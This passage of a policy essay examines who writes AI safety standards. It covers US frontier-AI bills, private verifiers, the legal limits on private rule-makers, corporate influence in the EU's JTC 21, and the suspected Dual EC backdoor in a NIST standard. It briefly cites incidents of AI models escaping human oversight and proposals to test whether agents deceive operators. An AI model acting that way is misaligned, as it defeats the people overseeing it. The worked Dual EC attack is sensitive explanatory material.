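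Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These would bind "large" developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines them as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Like SB 53, the bill would require a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and to explain how it incorporates widely accepted practices. A government minimum would make it harder for developers to escape liability by promising very little in their frameworks.

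Each large developer would also need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face a review of whether their safeguards are good enough. A licensed private body, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), would conduct that review. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive analysis, draws the same distinction between checking compliance and judging adequacy.

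Verifiers would apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model might help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths if the probability is one in a million, and 100 deaths if it is one in a thousand. The verifier's decision could depend on which probability it accepts, but it is hard to see what test could reliably tell the two apart.

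The bill would leave much of that judgement to the verifiers. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The most important technical choices might therefore appear in private licence applications rather than in a NIST standard. Two verifiers could win licences with different methods, and a developer could hire the one whose method suited it.

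Other provisions could reduce the risk of capture. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would see unredacted material and report at least every six months. They could lose their licences if models they had verified proved inadequately safe, unless they had flagged the problem and the developer had not fixed it. Congress's audit office would report every year on their independence.

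The duty to hire a verifier would start no earlier than one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity to take a client. If no suitable organisation applied, the duty would never start. Europe's late standards suggest that this could matter, because here too, a legislature would have tied a duty to work that it could not compel private experts to do.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, which could be renewed only with a new finding. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary. The bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

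Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

### Rival proposals

Virginia Democrat Mark Warner's July bill on frontier models would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the board would develop the technical evaluations used to decide which models count as frontier models. The bill would cover any model that performs well at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health, however much computing power went into it. A test written at NIST would therefore determine who has duties under the law. The government would get mandatory access to these models, but the director of the National Security Agency would offer only guidance on fixing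 problems.

On 7 October, Cantwell released a framework that goes much further than S. 3952. NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering risks such as loss of control, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who wanted national security experts to test for weapons risks and thought outside groups might be suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has not decided how to enforce the standards.

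Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the same committee, favours a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard that addresses the "patchwork of state laws". He has not explained who would write the rules the judges apply, and without agreed rules the judges would have to make their own.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside review. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft by early December. Warner has an unrelated bill of the same name, on AI-generated abuse imagery.

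California Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate at about the same time. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They find that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime, and would all let the government block dangerous models.

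| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Does it bind? | Who tests | Who can order a correction | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | NIST, with its AI centre | No | The centre, by agreement | Nobody | Stays, but states can't regulate with information given to the centre |
| S. 3952 | NIST's AI centre | No | No mandatory tester reported | Nobody | No position reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary sets minimums; verifiers propose methods | Yes | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary in emergencies; courts for other breaches | July text blocks new overlapping duties; revision keeps stronger laws |
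| Warner's July bill | NIST-based board writes evaluations | Access is mandatory, fixes are voluntary | Federal government | Nobody; the NSA director gives guidance | No position reported |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Yes | Government and outside groups | Undecided | No position reported |
| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce regulator | Yes | Outside reviewers, under the regulator's regime | Federal government | Stronger laws stay |
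| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Yes | Under the regulator's regime | Federal government, which can refuse release | Stronger laws stay |
| Cruz's position | Undecided | Undecided | "Independent judges" | Undecided | A federal standard would address the patchwork |

Other lawmakers would instead give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, through the AI Kill Switch Act described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

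### Government rules or private verifiers

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for federal rules that would let states set stricter ones.

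Binding standards can build on existing government practice. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The agencies would have six months, which is optimistic given JTC 21's delays, although a few agencies may agree faster than a large committee.

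There is a reasonable case for keeping standards voluntary. NIST depends on companies for access to models and technical knowledge, and they may share less with an agency whose findings can lead to penalties. A mandatory test can also stay in force after it stops being useful. The drawback is that a company can decline a voluntary test exactly when it expects a bad result.

Supporters of licensed private verifiers want to combine binding duties with outside expertise. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Developers certified by one of these bodies would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their AI caused. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year, defends a similar arrangement as a way to avoid a single politicised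 regulator. Competing verifiers could try different methods and abandon bad ones sooner than an agency could amend a rule.

Verifiers would also compete for business from the companies they judge. A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one, because even a lenient verifier's certificate would bring legal protection. The risk grows if verifiers face little liability, and the June draft would have given them a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Some in the industry worry instead that audits would be too strict, and one critic complained to the Washington Examiner of that draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

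ARI would have the government do most of the checking at first. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it and hand it over only if a healthy market develops. ARI's more detailed proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), would eventually have the government assign a verifier for each kind of risk, which removes the incentive to please a client. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

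ARI and the institute seem right about the starting point. Officials who license verifiers must be able to tell a good testing plan from a bad one, so the government needs to hire experts even if verification is private. But developers may have to hire auditors before this argument is settled. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, while Congress is still debating what they should check.

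Developers are also trying to shape the statute. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

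### The constitutional limit on private rule-makers

The Constitution limits the power Congress can give private bodies. The leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a law that let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over competitors with opposing interests.

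Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's authority. Private experts may therefore draft a rule if a public official makes the final decision.

The Amtrak cases tested this distinction on performance standards. A 2008 law told the Federal Railroad Administration and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, to write standards for train punctuality together, and allowed an arbitrator to decide if they couldn't agree. Freight railroads, which own much of the track, objected that Amtrak was helping to regulate them. A federal appeals court agreed, ruling in 2013 that Amtrak was a private body exercising government power. The Supreme Court overturned this in 2015,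 holding that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose.

In 2016, the appeals court held that the law violated due process, despite Amtrak's public status, because it gave a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors. In 2018, the court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest stand, because without that clause Amtrak could not impose standards that the Federal Railroad Administration opposed.

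The most recent major ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), involved a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needs, and telecommunications companies contribute based on those estimates. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because the company only advises and the commission keeps the power to decide. Under the commission's rules, an estimate counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

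Most of the AI proposals are well within what these cases allow. NIST is a federal agency, so Congress can rely on its standards without delegating to a private body. When an agency makes a private standard compulsory, it normally chooses a specific edition, so later changes by its private authors don't automatically become law. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would recommend corrective actions, but the Under Secretary would write the rules on when those actions are mandatory, and only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order.

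A law that let verifiers impose penalties themselves would be legally riskier. A private authority that regulates horse racing under federal supervision lost twice in one appeals court. In 2022 the court objected that the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them, and Congress then gave the commission the power to rewrite them. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but not the private enforcement. Other appeals courts disagreed, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. The 2022 objection would be a problem for a system like the EU's, in which the European Commission can reject a standard but may not change its technical content.

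States also limit delegation to private bodies. The Texas Supreme Court applies an eight-part test, which it set out in 1997 when it struck down the powers of a foundation that fought boll weevils, a cotton pest. A safe harbour is less vulnerable to such a challenge than a mandate, because nobody has to use it.

These rules protect companies from private rule-makers better than they protect the public from capture. Courts ask whether an official had the power to reject a private body's proposal, but seldom how carefully the official reviewed it. An Under Secretary with a small staff could approve every verifier's plan after a brief review, and the arrangement would probably still be constitutional.

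## Who writes the standards and how companies gain influence

A light official review is riskier if one group of companies has dominated the drafting. The most detailed evidence on this is about JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, although it meets in private. Mélanie Gornet joined France's standards body in January 2023 and began attending one of JTC 21's working groups that June. Her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), draws on those meetings and on interviews with 16 committee members. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. All of Gornet's interviewees and several of the campaign group's are anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to check.

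### How a draft takes shape

A standard begins as a proposal for a "work item". An expert needs the support of a national standards body to propose one, and countries must then agree to it at a plenary meeting, which takes place roughly every three months. A working group takes on the project. Its convenor runs the discussions, and an editor collects comments and directs the drafting. Other experts send in written contributions, often based on work they have already done.

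A company has an advantage if it already has an internal policy on what a standard will cover. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its own policy and so shape what the other participants discuss. It then has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

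Small firms do this too. The head of one told Gornet that getting countries to adopt the firm's definitions was "indirect business development", because customers would find that its product did exactly what the standard described. Another interviewee estimated that 80% of the work is agreeing on what terms mean, after which setting requirements is much easier. Experts who join after the group has defined its terms can therefore change much less.

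Regular attendance is expensive because experts typically cover their own travel costs. Gornet found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. An officer on a national AI committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

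Regular attendance became more valuable in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC adopted the exceptional measures described earlier. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that only experts who were already active could join the small drafting groups. It adds that a draft that won the vote at public enquiry could go straight to publication, without the national bodies' final vote on the revised text. After some experts objected, the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan that took account of their concerns.

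Participants can also gain influence by withholding agreement. JTC 21 works by consensus, which one of Gornet's interviewees defined as a "lack of a sustained opposition". Others mentioned support from about two-thirds of countries, but the threshold depends on the decision, and objectors have to give good reasons. These rules favour anyone who prefers a vague standard. Supporters of a specific requirement, such as a minimum number of tests, have to persuade most participants, while an opponent only has to keep raising reasonable objections.

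According to one interviewee, the largest technology companies have a common interest in empty standards or none at all. Small companies also work together to stop larger ones from blocking their projects, and civil society experts share strategy with academics. Another interviewee warned against assuming fixed blocs, because people who oppose each other on one point often agree on the next.

### One company in several delegations

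A multinational can join the national standards body in every EU country where it has a branch, which lets it send experts from several countries to JTC 21. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, had raised their hands and given very similar opinions.

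In a meeting, participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so they could mistake one company's position for agreement among seven countries. It is even harder to tell whom consultants represent, because they don't have to declare their clients. Some of the campaign group's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office, but the group names no example.

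Several delegations matter because the national bodies hold the votes. Each body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. By the campaign group's count, industry has more than half the seats on the French committee and civil society has 4%. Two of the 89 members of the British committee are from civil society, and 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch committee are from industry.

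Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present their national body's agreed position, but Gornet's interviewees said that heads of delegation have to improvise when a debate departs from the plan. Their tone can also matter. One committee member told the campaign group, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

Microsoft also co-hosted the February 2024 plenary in its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. This is weak evidence of influence over the text. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that hosting rotates among the national bodies and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin.

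### Starting from an international text

JTC 21 can adopt documents from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), instead of writing its own. Agreements between the European and international bodies give priority to international work that meets European needs. Adopting a finished text saves time, and European experts have helped write some of SC 42's documents.

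Basing European standards on ISO/IEC texts also moves important choices to a committee where companies are stronger. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, according to its progress chart. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the international texts, and six of those editors worked for companies. An expert who sat on both committees said industry lobbying had kept many ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. Only requirements can help give a European standard its legal effect.

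There are no good figures on who attends the international meetings. The most recent figures the campaign group found come from a 2004 study of ISO, where industry and consultants together made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations made up 3%.

The arrangement affects subjects that the AI Act regulates. In November 2025, ETUC listed several projects led by ISO, including a standard on AI system logging, methods for evaluating language systems and methods for testing the robustness of neural networks. JTC 21's experts could contribute to the vote on the logging standard through their national bodies, but a union delegate who sits on JTC 21 for a partner organisation cannot do so without joining a national body.

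### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name, then added people clearly described as members in others' posts or on event pages. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

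US companies employed nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on it. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person there.

The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. The sample may have too many consultants, although the group sees no reason to suspect that some kinds of member declare themselves more readily than others. Consultants sell their knowledge of standards, so they gain more than civil servants do from advertising it on LinkedIn.

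Even the committee's size is uncertain. The Commission counted more than 200 experts in January 2025, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives a figure of more than 300. The figure of more than 1,000 cited earlier may count people once for each working group they join. Gornet saw the register of one working group, which listed 218 people, and five groups of that size would have about 1,090 registrations. The register gave only each person's name, email address and national body, so she looked up their employers online.

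JTC 21 also surveyed its own members in March 2025, and the result seems to contradict the other two counts.

| Count | People covered | Source of affiliations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people who appear to be JTC 21 members | LinkedIn and other web pages | 55% from companies or consultancies |
| Gornet | 218 people registered in Working Group 4 | Membership register and web searches | About 75% from private organisations; almost a third of all members from transnational companies |
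| JTC 21 questionnaire, as reported by the European Commission | Working group members | Members' own answers | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

The sources conflict partly because they categorize people differently. Gornet counts everyone outside government and academia as private, including consumer groups and staff of standards bodies. A trade unionist therefore counts as private in her data but as non-industry in the questionnaire. "Independent" could also include freelance consultants. Two months before the survey, the Commission had accepted that industry was still the majority, and it gave no response rate or breakdown when it cited the survey result. Until someone publishes those details, the questionnaire is the weakest evidence of the three, although membership may also have changed.

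A head count can show that some groups find it much easier to take part, but not who wrote a clause or whose objection removed one. Civil society's share of the membership is 9%, but if only five people write a standard, two of them could come from civil society, or none. Companies also have different interests. A manufacturer that buys AI systems may want stricter duties on its suppliers, and counting both as "industry" would hide that disagreement.

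### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of the working group that handles risk and quality management. On 16 July, still without an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions (case 1974/2025/MIK).

The group argued that people should know who drafts texts that become part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing members' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes. It also wanted a better balance of interests. In August the Commission responded to the original request and said it held no such documents. Its officials can see the membership list on an online platform, but the list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

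The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect, among other things, a list of members with their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaign group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho thought this hard to reconcile with court rulings that require the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

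In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but maintained that the public had no right to see drafts or minutes. It also rejected expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude the companies that build AI systems.

Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She said the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the committee and tried to include more groups, but transparency was still unresolved. The Court of Justice had ordered finished standards to be disclosed but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

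Her decision is dated 25 November 2026, and her office announced it two days later. According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken "concrete steps" to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave the standards "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and was trying to include more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so. Her office put that request in the headline of its announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

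Both sides can find support in this outcome. The Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies, so the decision covers only the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. The Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding.

### The defence of the system

The strongest reason to include companies is that they know how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards. A committee without them could easily require a test that nobody can run. The Commission therefore has a good objection to expert-group rules on conflicts of interest. Its objection to the disclosure rules is less convincing, because a company could still send the same engineer if the public knew who employed her.

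CEN and CENELEC also have rules meant to prevent domination. Under guidelines they agreed with the Commission, they follow the World Trade Organization's principles of openness and transparency. Anyone can apply to join through a national body, and academics and small-business experts usually don't pay the membership fee. The mirror committees are a further check, because even a company whose employee heads a national delegation first has to win over the other members in that country.

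The code of conduct is more ambiguous. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. In the fuller text that the European Commission supplied, this ban applies only when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Many policy seminars have a similar rule to help people speak freely. At least one member evidently read the code more broadly, telling the campaign group that the confidentiality rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

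The EU funds some of the participants who would otherwise be missing. It gives consumers' representatives (ANEC) an average of €1.37 million a year, environmental groups (ECOS) €833,000 and trade unions (ETUC) €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part.

All four organisations follow JTC 21, though ECOS is less active. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards holds a powerful position running the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, but none of the four can vote on the finished standards. The Commission says that civil society is better represented in JTC 21 than in standards work for other product safety laws, which is plausible given how small a part civil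 society used to play.

### What happened to the texts

Confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from comparing successive drafts, so the evidence on whether companies changed the text comes mainly from participants' later accounts of disputes. The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, which the Commission ruled unsuitable because of its definition of risk.

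An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use this standard for the AI Act's quality management duty. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at the international level and was also JTC 21's editor for the item. The companies had a finished text and an editor who knew it well, but the committee did not adopt it whole. It agreed to start a new project and go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act.

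According to the same expert, the definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit, and nobody on the international committee had challenged it until the question came up in JTC 21. In October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on its own draft, which became EN 18286.

This is good evidence that companies do not simply control the committee. But the experts who resisted had unusually strong support from both the wording of the AI Act and the Commission.

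The dispute also delayed work on the standard by more than a year. Some of the campaign group's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing such delays to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and people who sincerely preferred the international text would have caused the same delay.

A second case is the "AI trustworthiness framework", which covers logging, transparency and human oversight in one part and accuracy and robustness in another. Gornet, who attended the working group drafting it, warns that it may largely repeat existing ethical principles and legal requirements. That would suit a company that wanted an empty standard, but she gives other explanations, including the immaturity of the technology and engineers' unfamiliarity with fundamental rights. She also thinks standards bodies write in general terms to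 avoid making hard value choices. A vague text alone is therefore poor evidence of capture. The group has since revised the scope of both parts, and each is now supposed to contain requirements as well as guidance.

Union and consumer delegates describe mixed results. Several people from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved the protection of fundamental rights through working-group debates, where participants build consensus by argument and don't need a national vote. Dornier agreed that participation was wider than usual but wanted to see whether it would last through the votes. Giorgi accepted that standards bodies are useful for settling technical details but objected to leaving decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations. Giving unions more seats on the committee would not resolve that objection.

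## How a suspected backdoor entered a NIST cryptographic standard

JTC 21's members can argue with a company whose proposal they distrust. Hidden influence is harder to resist because the other drafters don't know a contribution's purpose. The random-number generator mentioned earlier, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and also intercepts foreign ones. NIST published it in 2006. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Cryptographers call this kind of weakness a backdoor.

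The drafting record is unusually full, drawing on leaked documents, freedom-of-information requests and an outside review that NIST commissioned, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST, 2014).

### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption depends on keys that outsiders can't guess, and computers make those keys from random numbers. A computer can collect only a little physical randomness, so it uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch that into as many numbers as it needs. The generator keeps an internal number, called its state. At each step it calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

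Some of a random number generator's outputs are public. When a browser opens a secure web page, it uses a protocol called TLS, in which the browser and the server first send each other random values unencrypted. They then use more random numbers, often from the same generators, to make their secret keys. A generator is therefore safe only if nobody can work out its internal state from a public output. An eavesdropper who can work out the state may recover the keys and read the traffic, including traffic recorded years earlier, without breaking the encryption itself.

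### How the backdoor works

Dual EC relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points into a third. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can do this quickly even when s is enormous, but on a large curve it has no practical way to work out s from Q and sQ.

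The standard specifies two points, P and Q. When the generator is in state s:

- its output is the x-coordinate of sQ, with the top 16 bits removed;
- its next state is the x-coordinate of sP.

On the curve in most common use, an x-coordinate has 256 bits, so each step produces 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

P and Q look unrelated, but on these curves there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Someone who is simply handed the two points can't find d. The person who chose them could easily know it, by picking d first and calculating one point from the other. If that person sees an output and works out the point sQ, multiplying it by d gives

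d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state.

A tiny curve shows the whole attack, leaving out the removal of bits. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 and the point Q = (5,1). Its first nine multiples are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kQ | (5,1) | (6,3) | (10,6) | (3,1) | (9,16) | (16,13) | (0,6) | (13,7) | (7,6) |

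The next nine have the same x-coordinates in reverse order, so 10Q matches 9Q and 15Q matches 4Q. The designer secretly picks d = 3 and publishes Q = (5,1) and P = 3Q = (10,6).

Suppose a user's generator is in state 5. It outputs 9, the x-coordinate of 5Q. Its next state is 3, the x-coordinate of 5P, which is the same point as 15Q.

The attacker sees only the 9. Putting x = 9 into the equation gives y² = 749, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, so y is 1 or 16. The attacker takes the point (9,16), triples it and gets (3,16). Starting from (9,1) would have given (3,1), which has the same x-coordinate. Either way, the generator's new state is 3, so the attacker can predict that the next output will be 10, the x-coordinate of 3Q, without knowing that the generator started in state 5.

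On a curve this small, anyone could find d by trying all 18 possibilities. The real curve has roughly 10⁷⁷ points.

Removing 16 bits from the output hardly slows the attack. The attacker tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits. About half of them, or about 32,000, correspond to points on the curve, and each of these gives a candidate for the next state. The attacker uses each candidate to predict the next few bytes and keeps the one whose prediction matches the output. The Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson (2007), in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, tested this with constants of their own. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

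A designer can rule this out by generating Q from a published seed with a one-way function. Anyone can then check that the designer could not have chosen d.

### How the NSA's design entered three standards

NIST and the NSA worked together on two documents at once, one for NIST and one for X9, a private American committee that writes standards for the financial industry. The NIST cryptographer John Kelsey recalls in his slides *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) that each agency supplied two of the four generators. Dual EC, one of the NSA's, was at least a hundred times slower than the others, but its supporters argued that it offered more assurance because its security depended on a single well-known mathematical problem.

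Dual EC entered the X9 draft in 2003 and soon reached ISO. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct what happened there. ISO already had its own draft on random-number generation, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on that draft, 19 had approved it. The US delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on the unfinished X9 text. ISO's 2005 standard included Dual EC. This was procedurally proper, and it gave the Americans the same advantage that companies in JTC 21 gain by arriving with a finished text.

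In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially "the public key for some random private key". Anyone with that private key can calculate d. Johnson added that Q could have come from a more open method, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later wrote that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

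NIST published the standard in June 2006 as Special Publication 800-90. It listed two NIST employees as authors and mentioned its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements. Kelsey concedes that this practice made it hard for readers to know whether the NSA was involved.

### The warnings

Members of the X9 committee knew of the possible backdoor well before NIST published the standard. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, described it in a patent application in January 2005. They wanted to patent both the use of the backdoor to give law enforcement access to encrypted data and methods of avoiding it. They apparently didn't tell the committee about it, but Niels Ferguson did later that year.

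According to Kelsey, whom Bernstein and colleagues cite, the NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". It also wanted devices that already used those points to be eligible for government certification. NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points and advising them not to.

Separately, in 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that Dual EC's output was slightly biased. The obvious remedy was to discard more bits of each output, which would also have defeated the backdoor. Shumow and Ferguson later suggested discarding half. On the usual curve, this would have raised the number of values an attacker had to try from 2¹⁶ to 2¹²⁸, which is far beyond any computer. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in NIST's review, writes that NIST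 left the bias in place at the NSA's urging.

In March 2007 NIST revised the algorithm so that it updated its state once more after each request. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this, and that the one NIST chose helped attackers. Some programs mix in extra data, such as the time, before asking for new numbers. Under the 2006 version, this could stop an attacker from working out the next state from a public output, even if the attacker guessed the extra data correctly. After the revision, an attacker who guessed correctly could work out the next state. The change looks suspicious in hindsight, but it made little difference to the attacks that researchers later carried out on real software.

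Shumow and Ferguson made the problem widely known in August 2007, in a short talk at a cryptography conference. On one slide they wrote, in capitals, that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally adding a backdoor. On another they wrote that they didn't know how Q had been chosen. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances.

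NIST replied to Schneier that "we have no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. The lack of evidence was a poor test, because a Q made from a secret number looks exactly like one chosen at random. Outsiders could show that a backdoor was possible, but they couldn't tell from the published constants whether anyone had the secret numbers.

### How it got into products

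Most cryptographers had dismissed Dual EC by the end of 2007, but companies continued to ship it, partly because of NIST's certification programme, in which laboratories test cryptographic products for sale to federal agencies. The laboratories' tests covered only the NSA's points, so a product had to use those points to be certified for Dual EC. If a company had followed NIST's appendix and made safer points, that would not have helped it get certified. NIST told its reviewers that it knew of nobody who had tried. More than 50 certified products or components included Dual EC, although NIST cautioned that many may never have used it.

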